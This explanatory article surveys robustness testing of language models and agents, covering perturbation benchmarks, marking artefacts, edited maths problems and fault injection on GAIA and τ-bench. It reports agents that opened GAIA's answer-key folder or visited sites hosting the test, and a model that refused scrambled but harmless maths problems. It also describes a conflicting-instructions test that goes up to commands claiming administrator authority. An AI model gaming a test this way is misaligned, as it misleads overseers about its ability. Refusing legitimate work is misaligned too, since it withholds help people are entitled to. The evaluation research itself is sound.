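Here *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the combined length of both texts. If a tester requests level 3 but the result measures as level 2, it counts as level 2. Conflicting instructions have a different scale, which runs from a mild suggestion to a command presented as having an administrator's authority.

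Golsefid summarizes each family with two numbers. *Stability* is accuracy with each test weighted by its severity:

stability = (total severity of the tests answered correctly) / (total severity of all the tests)

Suppose a model passes tests with severities of 0.1 and 0.2 and fails one with a severity of 0.5. Its accuracy is 2/3, or 0.67, but its stability is only 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, because stability weights each test by its severity and the model failed the one where the text had changed most. A weak model has low stability even if the changes don't affect its performance, so interpreting stability requires a baseline score.

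The *collapse point* is the lowest level at which accuracy is below 80% of the model's own baseline. For a baseline of 0.90, the threshold is 0.72. If accuracy at the five levels is 0.89, 0.86, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.73, the collapse point is level 4, even though accuracy rises back above the threshold at level 5.

The table shows the stability of four models, with any collapse point in brackets.

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
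|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Paraphrase | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Typing noise | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 (2) |
| Formatting | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 (1) | 0.729 |
| Padding | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 (3) | 0.776 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 (5) | 0.740 (5) | 0.692 (2) | 0.561 (4) |
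| Unanswerable questions | 0.695 (3) | 0.662 (3) | 0.709 (3) | 0.768 (5) |

The two stronger models stayed within three points of their baselines in the first five families. Of the other two, GPT-4o mini struggled with extra text, while Phi-4-mini handled extra text well but struggled with typing noise. An average over all the families would have hidden this difference.

Every model collapsed under conflicting instructions, but this family of perturbations least clearly preserves the correct answer. If a prompt states a problem and then tells the model to disregard part of it, a model that obeys may be doing what the writer wants. Golsefid counts only the original answer as correct, and only a language-model judge checks that the meaning is unchanged.

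None of the four models was among the strongest of 2026, so the collapse points are weak evidence about the newest systems. The problems are also public and keep their original answers, so memorization could have helped the models.

### The cliff at level five

When Golsefid pools all seven families, accuracy falls slowly up to level 4 and then steeply. At level 5 it is 0.65 for o4-mini, down from a baseline of 0.98, and between 0.41 and 0.46 for the other models. Most of this steep drop probably comes from a change in the kind of question, rather than from the sudden failure that a severity scale should reveal.

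The five levels of the unanswerable family are different types of fault, not ordered by strength. At level 1 the problem lacks essential information, and the models detected this in 92–95% of cases. Level 5 has impossible premises, as in "Anna has 6 eggs and breaks 9 of them. How many are left?" Phi-4-mini scored 0.47 on these problems. The other three models scored 0.07 or 0.08 because they usually did the subtraction and gave a number.

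Mixing unanswerable questions with ordinary ones can by itself produce a sharp drop in accuracy. If a third of the tests at level 5 have impossible premises, and o4-mini scores 0.07 on those and 0.94 on the rest, its pooled accuracy is 0.65, which matches the reported figure. Conflicting instructions also contributed, since o4-mini fell below its threshold of 0.784 on the strongest ones. But it never collapsed under paraphrase, noise, formatting, irrelevant sentences or padding. A curve of accuracy against severity for only the perturbations that preserve the answer would show how gracefully the models degrade. Instead of a curve, the unanswerable questions need a bar for each type of fault.

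The failures on impossible premises are still informative, although the prompt may have encouraged them by telling the models to return a final number. The models didn't follow that instruction when information was missing. But those problems left them nothing to calculate, while "6 − 9" can be calculated, and a model told to give a number may simply give the result. Repeating the test with a prompt that explicitly allows "this is impossible" would show whether the models failed to detect the fault or detected it and followed the instruction anyway.

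### Characters are a poor unit of difficulty

Golsefid's severity formula measures how much text has changed, regardless of its meaning. Adding 50 characters to a 100-character problem gives a severity of 1 − 200/250 = 0.2. This is the same whether the added sentence is about the weather or about the eggs that Anna's brother bought, though the second is much more likely to mislead a solver. Turning a sentence from active to passive can move most of its characters without making it harder to understand.

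How much a perturbation changes a text's characters is also a weak guide to how much it changes the meaning. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, used a language model to judge whether each text in a large set of perturbations still meant the same. The rank correlation between its judgments and the amount of character change was only −0.37.

In the table above, padding changes a great deal of text, yet Phi-4-mini's stability under it was higher than its baseline accuracy, while the model collapsed at the second level of typing noise. Golsefid sets the boundaries between levels separately for each family, so level 3 noise is not necessarily as severe as level 3 padding. Hendrycks and Dietterich had the same problem with fog and blur, and used AlexNet's errors as a common scale. For text, testers could define severity by how much longer people take to solve the changed problem, or how many more mistakes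 they make.

Weighting by characters affects stability. A separate problem is that chance can produce a false collapse point, because each level of a family has only roughly 120 tests. Suppose that GPT-4o mini's true accuracy is 0.75 at all five levels, above its threshold of 0.714. Its measured accuracy at any one level will still be below the threshold about 18% of the time. The chance that this happens on at least one of the five levels, giving the model a false collapse point, is about 64%. Requiring two consecutive levels below the threshold would make false collapse points much rarer.

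### Wrong answers or wrong marking

Some of the sensitivity in these experiments may come from the marking. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve templates with different instructions and answer formats. The standard way to mark a multiple-choice question is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text. Marked this way, Gemma 2 9B scored from 25% to 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, depending on the template. When the model instead wrote an answer and another language model checked it against the key, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point.

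When a model is about to write "The correct option is", the probabilities of the bare letters reveal little about whether it knows the answer. Rules that search a written answer for an expected phrase can also miss a correct answer that is worded differently. On a set of maths problems, a marking program that could recognize equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as the language-model judge did. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artefact of rigid marking.

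*Brittlebench* shows how much results depend on how answers are marked. The March version marked downloadable models by comparing the probabilities they assigned to the answer options. A revision in October 2026 describes having the model reason first and then write its answer inside a tag, from which a program extracts it. The table shows each version's baseline scores and the points each model lost when the prompt was surrounded by quotation marks or line breaks.

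| | March baseline | Quotation marks | Line breaks | October baseline | Quotation marks | Line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 43.5 | 21.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.7 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 78.5 | 16.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 54.8 | 6.7 | 10.7 | 81.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 |

The change in procedure is the most likely reason for most of these differences. Qwen3 32B's baseline score rose by 27 points, more than the model lost to any perturbation in this table. Line breaks were the most damaging padding in March but nearly harmless in October, when quotation marks were the most damaging. The largest drop without solved examples rose from 12 points in March to almost 22 in October.

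That new maximum comes from Llama 3.1 8B, and the scoring probably inflates it. When the prompt also contained solved examples, quotation marks reduced the model's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. Random guessing would score above 20%, so the scoring program must have failed to find a valid answer in many of the replies. A reply without a clear answer would also annoy a user, but this formatting fault is weak evidence of whether the model could solve the problem.

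In an extreme case from the revision, splitting and misspelling words in a programming benchmark reduced Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the broken words into their programs, writing "numbe r" where the code needed "number", and the programs no longer ran. A stray space that would be harmless in an English sentence can alter a programming task, so it is doubtful that these perturbations were answer-preserving.

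Synonyms also lower scores less when marking is looser. On the reading test used by Kostić and colleagues, the model has to find a phrase in a passage. The average loss over the 23 models is 4.2 points if the answer must match the key exactly, 3.4 if overlapping words earn partial credit, and 1.8 if a program scores similarity of meaning. Part of this difference arises because partial credit also reduces the points lost for real mistakes.

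Marking doesn't explain the whole drop in accuracy. Romanou and colleagues retested Claude Opus 4.5 on typos, deleted words and extra spaces, excluding every question where the marking program couldn't extract an answer. Accuracy still fell by 2.8 points, or by 2.4 when the model reasoned step by step. In the main results, the same three perturbations lowered accuracy by an average of 5.1 points, though that average weights the benchmarks differently.

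The human check by Hua and colleagues also supports their conclusion less than they suggest. People marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 ARC-Challenge questions in all twelve templates. The model was right in some templates and wrong in others on 14% of these questions, and on 27% of questions sampled from all six benchmarks. Its average score on ARC-Challenge still barely changed because the gains and losses cancelled out, as they did in Reynolds's analysis of the nonsense-word experiment. A steady average helps someone compare models, but a person who asks one question in one wording may still get a wrong answer because of that wording.

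Language-model judges can be inconsistent too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two models to choose the better of two responses, using two judging prompts with the same meaning. One judge's usual choice was the same under both prompts on eight of ten questions, and the other's on seven. Ten questions is a very small sample, and choosing the better response is harder than comparing an answer with a key. When Hua and colleagues replaced their judge with one from another company, the scores hardly changed. For questions with a definite answer, a judge is therefore better than rigid matching, provided that people check a sample of its verdicts.

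### What a perturbation tool has to fix

The amount of damage described as "typos" varies widely across these experiments. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) swapped neighbouring letters at a severity setting of 0.1, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90% to 70% on 100 school maths problems, even when it reasoned step by step. In Golsefid's test of similar problems, the stability of GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, under typing noise was only four points below its baseline accuracy. Without the exact recipe for each kind of noise, we can't tell whether this difference comes from the models or the typos.

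Tran built an open-source tool to remove this ambiguity. It gives each of 68 perturbations a fixed name, definition and set of adjustable settings, and applies one perturbation at a time. The user also supplies a *seed*, a number that determines the random choices, so the same seed produces the same misspellings on any computer.

When there are several perturbations, the record also has to include their order. If the tool capitalizes each word of "hello world" and then merges them, the result is "HelloWorld", but the reverse order gives "Helloworld". Order can also affect scores. When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of perturbations to MMLU questions for Qwen3 8B, some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45 points, and reversing the order changed the results.

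A seed can't ensure the same paraphrase each time when a language model writes it, and Tran excludes such rewrites from the tool's guarantee of identical output. Testers who use them should publish the rewritten questions so that others can test new models on the same text and look for faults like the one in the Maslow question.

The tool's definitions don't guarantee that a perturbed text keeps its meaning. In Tran's trial, a language-model judge found that every text with formatting changes kept its meaning, but only 74% of those with word-level changes did. These rates are rough because the trial used six original texts. Still, they show why each perturbation needs its own check on the questions a tester plans to use.

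Question-by-question results are worth publishing as well. One of Tran's perturbations, which swaps easily confused words such as "their" and "there", changed about fifty answers on each model tested but left average accuracy almost unchanged. The tool produces only the altered text, so the tester still has to record the full prompt, the number of runs and the rule for extracting an answer. In *Brittlebench*, a change to the extraction rule probably moved one model's baseline by 27 points.

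## Maths problems whose small edits change the solution

Most of the perturbations described so far don't change the method needed to solve a problem. A tester may also want to know whether a model notices when a small edit makes the usual method wrong, such as one in which Anna breaks three eggs in each box. It is unclear whether an admissible family should include such edits, because a slack of 0.1 makes sense only if a competent solver should do about as well on the changed task.

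In 2023 Wu and colleagues tested language models on *counterfactual tasks*, which combine a familiar task with an unfamiliar rule. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, where each place is worth nine times the one to its right. Models kept some ability under the unfamiliar rules but did consistently worse. Most people would also do worse in base 9, which makes the drop hard to interpret, and the later experiments with competition problems have the same difficulty.

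### A simple edit and a hard edit

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) edits 279 problems from the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a public collection of American high-school competition problems. Each problem gets two new versions, both with a different answer from the original. A *simple edit* changes details such as numbers, and the original method still works. A *hard edit* is also small, but the original method fails and the new problem requires more advanced skills.

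Twelve doctoral students with strong backgrounds in maths wrote the edits and kept the wording as close to the original as they could. To make a hard edit, they might raise the degree of a polynomial, make a number so large that checking every case was impractical, or remove a symmetry that the short solution relied on. A second annotator checked each answer, and the researchers reviewed every problem on which the answer from OpenAI's o1-mini differed from the answer key. The researchers did not let models run programs, because a brute-force search would have solved many of the problems.

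In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, picked at random, give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people from ten. In ten of these, the three sit together, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12.

In the hard edit, the three present in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still sit together, but now with the second presenter in the middle. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose the presenters in order. Any of the ten people can be the second presenter, and that person's two neighbours can present first and third in either order, so 20 of these choices work. The probability is 20/720, or 1/36.

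Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that all three must sit together, stopped there and answered 1/12. It was right in ten of 20 attempts, and three of its ten wrong answers came from this mistake. The example also shows that whether the original method "fails" is a matter of degree, since a solver can keep the 1/12 and multiply it by 1/3, the chance that the person in the middle presents second.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the 18 models.

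| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

Simple edits barely changed the scores of the three strongest models, while hard edits lowered them by 14 to 16 points. The simple edits did expose memorization in one small model, MetaMath-13B. It solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 7.3% of their simple edits. For problems from the test set, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the simple edits.

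### Misapplied methods or harder problems

Huang and colleagues attribute many failures on hard edits to a subtler kind of memorization, in which a model applies a learned technique without checking that it still fits. They inspected 20 errors on problems where the model had solved an easier version, and estimated that such memorization caused 40% of the errors for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

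Misapplied methods accounted for 8 of the 20 errors, but their true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. On 56 problems, a fifth of the set, o1-mini solved an easier version but failed the hard edit. Misapplied methods would therefore account for about 8 of the 16 percentage points it lost, though the true figure could be as low as 4 or as high as 13.

Classifying the errors also takes judgement. "All three must sit together" is a correct step in the round-table problem, and a student who had never seen the original might stop there too. In another case, the original problem asks for all the whole numbers that satisfy an equation, while the hard edit changes the equation and asks for only the smallest. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini used a sound method to find both solutions, 10 and 13, but ignored the new instruction and gave both instead of just 10.

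Simple recitation explains little. Only 9 of o1-mini's 60 wrong answers on the hard edits matched the answer to the original problem.

The researchers also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly every model with the simple edits, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 58.4% to 83.2%. On the hard edits, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had previously got wrong but failed 24 it had previously got right, so its score stayed at 78.5%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the old solution can mislead as well as help. Some of those 48 answers would probably have changed on a second attempt anyway, and the counts don't exclude them. o1-mini scored 76.0% with an unrelated problem as the example, so there is no sign that the original solution did more harm than good.

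The greater weakness in the argument is that hard edits make problems harder by design, so even a careful solver would lose points. We can roughly estimate how many points with the simple model of difficulty that Recht and colleagues used for photographs. Suppose that the hard edits lower every model's transformed accuracy, Φ⁻¹ of its score, by the same amount. The average reduction over the 18 models is 0.66. Subtracting this from each model's transformed original score predicts final scores of 82% for o1-mini, 78% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 69% for o1-preview, 41% for GPT-4o and 39% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five predictions are within four points of the actual scores.

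An equal increase in difficulty could therefore produce roughly this pattern by itself. That doesn't rule out misapplied methods, because the pattern would look much the same if all the models tended to misapply them.

Strong models can also score much lower when difficulty rises only a little, even on problems that nobody has edited to resemble others. Epoch AI, a research institute, grades competition problems by difficulty. In an analysis from the time of GPT-5, several models scored above 95% at every level from 2 to 5, but the best score at level 6 was 69%.

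GPT-5 shows the same contrast between rewording and added difficulty. When *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reworded competition problems, its score fell only from 97.7% to 96.9%. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote problems specifically to make them harder. GPT-5 lost accuracy on these, and the average loss across all models tested was 21.7% of the original score. Such losses are weak evidence that a model's method is fragile, because the rewriting was meant to add difficulty.

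### Holding difficulty constant

A fairer test would compare each hard edit with an unrelated, unpublished problem of the same difficulty. Suppose a model scores 94% on the originals, 84% on the unrelated problems and 78% on the hard edits. Ten of the lost points would then be due to difficulty, and the other six to the edits' resemblance to familiar problems. A tester would need about 670 problems of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point gap, so 279 would not be enough.

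People who have never seen the original problems would be the best judges of difficulty. Using models costs less, and *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) estimates difficulty from the performance of a group of reference models. Its estimates were reasonably consistent across groups, though the choice of models still mattered. But if the reference models all misapply the old method, their failures will make a hard edit look more difficult than it is. The tester will then match it with an unrelated problem that is too hard, and the comparison will hide the effect.

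Another solution is to make the edited problem *easier*, so that difficulty alone predicts a higher score. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) does this with 97 well-known puzzles. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, but proving this takes some ingenuity. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they clearly can, because the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

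All ten models did worse on the trivial versions. OpenAI's o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%. The researchers then moved 64 of the trivial puzzles to new settings with the same logic, so that the chameleons became football fans who change teams. All nine models tested on both settings did better with the new ones: GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. The most likely explanation is that resemblance to famous puzzles had caused errors. However, language models drafted the new versions and may have made some of them clearer.

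In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed competition problems by adding conditions that made the familiar solution wrong. One set of problems came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B, a downloadable reasoning model, was right when the researchers cut off its reasoning at different lengths, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

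| Limit on reasoning | Original problems | Edited problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 28.7% | 51.5% |
| 6,000 tokens | 50.0% | 39.7% |
| 10,000 tokens | 57.4% | 36.0% |
| No early cut-off | 72.8% | 29.6% |

Longer reasoning lowered the score on the edited problems by 22 points, which suggests that the model drifted back to the familiar problem as it went on. If the edited problems were simply harder, longer reasoning should have helped with them too. The model sometimes treated the new condition as a typo, which can be reasonable. Without a cut-off, adding a note that the problem had no typos and should be followed as written raised the score to between 36% and 43%. The edited set is also small and unusual, since a language model proposed 450 edits and only 34 passed the checks.

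### Logic problems built to order

Testers can control a problem's structure more precisely if they build it from scratch. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tests models on lists of conditions that each offer two alternatives, such as "Ann stays away or Ben comes". The model has to decide whether all the conditions can hold at once. This problem is called 2-SAT, and a computer can solve it quickly even when the list is long.

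Each condition can also be read as a pair of "if" statements. Consider four conditions about a party:

- If Ann comes, Ben comes.
- If Ben comes, Ann stays away.
- If Ann stays away, Cal comes.
- If Cal comes, Ann comes.

If Ann comes, the first two conditions imply that she stays away. If she stays away, the last two imply that she comes. The list is therefore contradictory, but deleting any one condition makes it consistent. This small edit reverses the answer without changing the method. A tester can also lengthen the reasoning by adding conditions to the loop, or lengthen only the text by adding conditions about other guests that don't affect the contradiction.

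Es-sebbani and colleagues tested seven downloadable models with ten problems per setting, each in six wordings. When the list of conditions was contradictory, Qwen3-Next-80B answered correctly 100% of the time with 5 conditions, 82% with 50 and 77% with 100. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell from 92% to 57% and then 40% at the same lengths.

A model can score 100% on consistent lists by always answering "yes", so the researchers also asked for an arrangement that satisfies every condition. In one family of consistent lists with 50 conditions, GPT-OSS-120B always gave the right verdict, but only 8% of its arrangements worked.

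The construction also separates the effect of length from that of logical structure. The researchers compared 75 relevant conditions with the same 75 plus 25 irrelevant ones, and with 100 relevant ones. Irrelevant conditions lowered scores in all three families of consistent lists. The six fixed wordings gave similar results, but accuracy fell by about 25 points when a language model turned the conditions into short stories. Shuffling the conditions affected scores in every family and raised them in one.

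With 75 conditions, models did worse on contradictions when the two halves of the loop were about equal than when one was long and the other short, perhaps because equal halves gave them two fairly long chains to follow. The designers had expected the opposite. So even a tester who knows a problem's exact structure still has to measure its difficulty.

### Problems that are only harder to read

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite boundary of an admissible family, where the mathematical problem and its answer stay exactly the same but the text becomes laborious to read. It applies 13 transformations to AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. One reverses the word order, and another alternates lines from two problems, only one of which must be solved. In the "vertical snake", the text runs down the first column of a grid, up the second, down the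 third and so on.

Each transformation must neither add nor remove mathematical information. A program must be able to reverse it exactly, and a person with pen and paper must be able to decode it. The prompt explains the transformation and tells the model to recover the original text before solving the problem, except for one transformation that only inserts "not not" before some words. These rules avoid the ambiguity that a paraphrase can introduce. Reversing text can still create a code that some software reads as an instruction to delete a character, so the researchers had to guard against this.

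GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while two downloadable models, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B, lost 47% and 53%. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the snaking text ran horizontally and 65% when it ran vertically. The corresponding scores for Qwen3-30B were 16% and about 1%.

Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its restrictions. These refusals don't measure its ability at maths. Some other failures may reflect the limit of 32,000 tokens per answer. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens and got nothing right.

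Decoding the transformed text is a task in itself, although Golikov and colleagues describe the difficulty as constant. If a model decodes 70% of the problems correctly and solves 95% of those, it will score 66.5%, about what Gemini 3.1 Pro scored on the vertical snake, even if it is excellent at maths. Testers could use a program to check the decoding against the original text, then compute accuracy only on the problems that the model decoded correctly. They could also time people on the same transformed text to check that decoding is easy for them.

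In a further experiment that required no decoding, the researchers gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and graded only the last answer. All five downloadable models did worse on that last problem as the number of earlier problems grew. Gupta, Liu and Zou (*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, 2026) gave five small downloadable models a maths problem among several others and told them which one to solve. The models were right 89.5% of the time with the statements in order, 76.3% with the statements shuffled within each problem, and 55.1% with statements from different problems mixed together.

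Whether such changes are admissible depends on the claim being tested. Pupils don't write their homework in a vertical snake, so a model's failure on that layout does little to undermine the claim that it can help them with maths. But software that copies text from a two-column page sometimes alternates lines from the two columns, much as one of the 13 transformations does. A claim that a model can solve problems from copied documents should therefore cover interleaved lines.

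An admissible family can also include hard edits if the tester changes the comparison. The tester can require the model to score nearly as well on the edited problems as on unrelated problems of the same difficulty, rather than on the originals. A slack of 0.1 then limits how much the model's score may drop because an edited problem looks familiar.

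## Software agents with faulty tools and altered interfaces

AI agents depend on tools such as search engines and booking systems, which can break or change in the middle of a task. A model that copes with badly copied text may still fail when a web page doesn't load. With agents, the part that fails is often an outside service, whereas the spacecraft engineers worried about failures in the computer itself.

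Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that leading companies define "agent" differently. OpenAI emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes a language model directing its own steps and use of tools. In the experiments below, an agent is a language model together with a controlling program. The model writes a request, such as a search for flights on 20 May. The program runs the search and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next request.

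### Two tests and fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, from which they used 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. The easiest questions take one or two steps and the hardest take six or more. Answers have to match the key exactly, apart from small differences in formatting. People typically get over 90% right.

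In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, and another language model plays the customer. A customer might want a one-way economy ticket from New York to Seattle, leaving after 11 a.m., with three checked bags and no insurance. The agent must follow the airline's rules, and it succeeds only if the booking database ends up in the right state.

Twenty-four of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench contain errors. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page lists answer keys that have the wrong passenger details or require cancellations the airline's rules forbid, and tasks set on dates that have already passed. The team used only the other 26 tasks.

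The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They date from early 2024 to spring 2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. The study ran each agent five times on every unchanged task to measure how much its results varied without perturbation.

The team also had to stop agents from finding GAIA's answers. According to its online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents could open a folder containing the answer key, and in many cases they went straight to websites hosting the test. The final results come from runs in which the team blocked these routes. An agent that looks up the answer may appear robust because it hardly needs to understand the question.

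### Faults, formats and paraphrases

To test fault tolerance, the researchers gave every tool call a 20% chance of a fault. Timeouts made up 30% of these faults, server errors 25%, rate-limit errors 20%, and lost connections 15%. The remaining 10% were incomplete, garbled or empty results, which an agent can more easily mistake for valid ones.

Another set of perturbations changed data formats and the names of a tool's inputs. In τ-bench, a departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", and the input "reservation_id" became "reservationId". A program translated the names back before each request reached the database, so the booking task stayed the same. In GAIA, these perturbations also altered the question. One example changed "2024-01-15" to "January 15, 2024" and added "please" and "thank you" to the question. The GAIA results for changed formats therefore partly measure how well agents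 tolerate rewording.

Rabanser and colleagues defined mild, medium and severe versions of the format changes but used only the medium version in their main results, so those results don't show how performance varies with severity.

For the paraphrases, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. One instruction asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a paraphrase of it mentions Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. A paraphrase could also lose a detail that the agent needs. The only quality filter the researchers describe removes versions shorter than ten characters, so some paraphrases may be easier or harder than the originals.

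### What the capped ratio leaves out

The robustness score for each kind of perturbation is the accuracy after it divided by baseline accuracy, capped at 1.

Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks. After the format changes, it fails ten of those 60 but solves ten that it used to fail. Its accuracy is still 60%, so the ratio is 1. Princeton University's *Methodology* page says a score of 1 means the perturbation caused no degradation, but a task-by-task measure like the robustness axiom would show ten drops. If each task is a booking for a different customer, ten customers who used to get the right booking no longer do.

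The cap also hides improvement. If the agent's accuracy rose from 60% to 72%, an uncapped ratio of 1.2 would prompt the tester to check whether the new version had made the tasks easier or the agent had been lucky.

Capping the ratio at 1 can also make a harmless perturbation look harmful. Suppose accuracy is 60% and a change has no real effect on it, but chance makes the measured accuracy 54% in half of all experiments and 66% in the other half. The ratios are 0.9 and 1.1, which average 1, but the cap lowers the 1.1 to 1 and the average to 0.95. Testers should therefore publish the uncapped ratio, along with the number of tasks lost and the number gained.

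A model can also have a high ratio while performing very poorly. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, solved only 20.5% of the τ-bench tasks but had an average robustness score of 0.979, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5 solved 79.5% but had a slightly lower robustness score of 0.973, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

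### Why faults did so little damage

Most agents lost almost no accuracy to tool faults or changed formats, but paraphrases affected some agents much more than others. The table shows the lowest, median and highest ratios among the 15 agents. The figures for both tests combined come from the Princeton University dashboard, and those for GAIA alone come from the university's *Benchmark* page for that test.

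| | Both tests: lowest | Median | Highest | GAIA alone: lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Changed formats | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical failures well but struggle with superficial rewording. Their outline of the fault-injection code suggests that this is partly because few of the faults reached the agents.

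In that outline, the program that triggers a fault also retries the call up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%. Since only 20% of calls trigger a fault at all, the agent sees one on about 2.1% of its calls. In a task with ten calls, it has a 19% chance of seeing any fault. Even an agent that gave up at the first one would keep about 81% of its accuracy. (The accompanying text describes the agent as doing the retrying, so the actual runs may have been harder than the outline implies.)

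The simulated faults are also unusually safe to retry. In the outline, a call that ends in a fault never runs, so a timeout always means the booking didn't happen. With a real payment system, the payment may go through just before the connection drops, and an agent that tries again charges the customer twice. A fault-tolerant agent would first check whether the payment had gone through, but it has no reason to in this test.

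Some evidence suggests that the agents recovered from the faults they encountered. Harder GAIA questions take more steps, so they expose agents to more faults. At a fault rate of 2.1% per call, an agent has a 6% chance of encountering at least one fault in three calls and a 35% chance in twenty. If agents usually failed after a fault, their ratios should be lower on harder questions. But for most models, the ratios for faults and changed formats stayed about the same across the three levels of difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues infer that robustness may depend more on the model than on the task.

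One agent in the table is an exception, keeping only 62% of its accuracy on GAIA when tools failed. Its other figures match those of GPT-5.2, which lost no accuracy to faults on τ-bench, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. An agent that gave up at every visible fault would score about this low if it made 22 or 23 calls per task, but the published figures don't show whether this agent did so.

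Individual ratios on τ-bench are imprecise because there are only 26 tasks. GPT-5.5's ratio of 0.919 for changed formats means it solved 19 tasks, down from an average of 20.7 before the change. Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of the lowest ratios for faults, 0.78, but it lost only about three tasks. On the original set of 50 tasks, its ratio was 1.00, according to Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google.

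### Paraphrases affect some agents more than others

The page for Google also shows how the ratios changed between generations of one company's models. Each cell lists the GAIA figure first, then the τ-bench figure.

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Tool faults | Changed formats | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% / 59.0% | 0.97 / 0.78 | 0.96 / 0.85 | 0.69 / 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% / 71.8% | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 0.79 |
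| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% / 82.1% | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% / 80.8% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.92 |

The newer models were more accurate and less sensitive to paraphrases, but Gemini 3.5 Flash still lost 12% of its accuracy on GAIA, or about nine or ten percentage points, when the questions were written in the style of a hurried user.

Faulty paraphrases may explain some of these losses, but probably not the largest ones. All the agents received the same rewritten questions, so if a fifth of those questions had been unanswerable, every agent that did well on the originals should have lost a lot of accuracy. But one agent with a baseline of 73.3% on GAIA had a ratio of 0.96. This argument is strong but not conclusive, because other paraphrases may have been easier and made up for some of that agent's losses.

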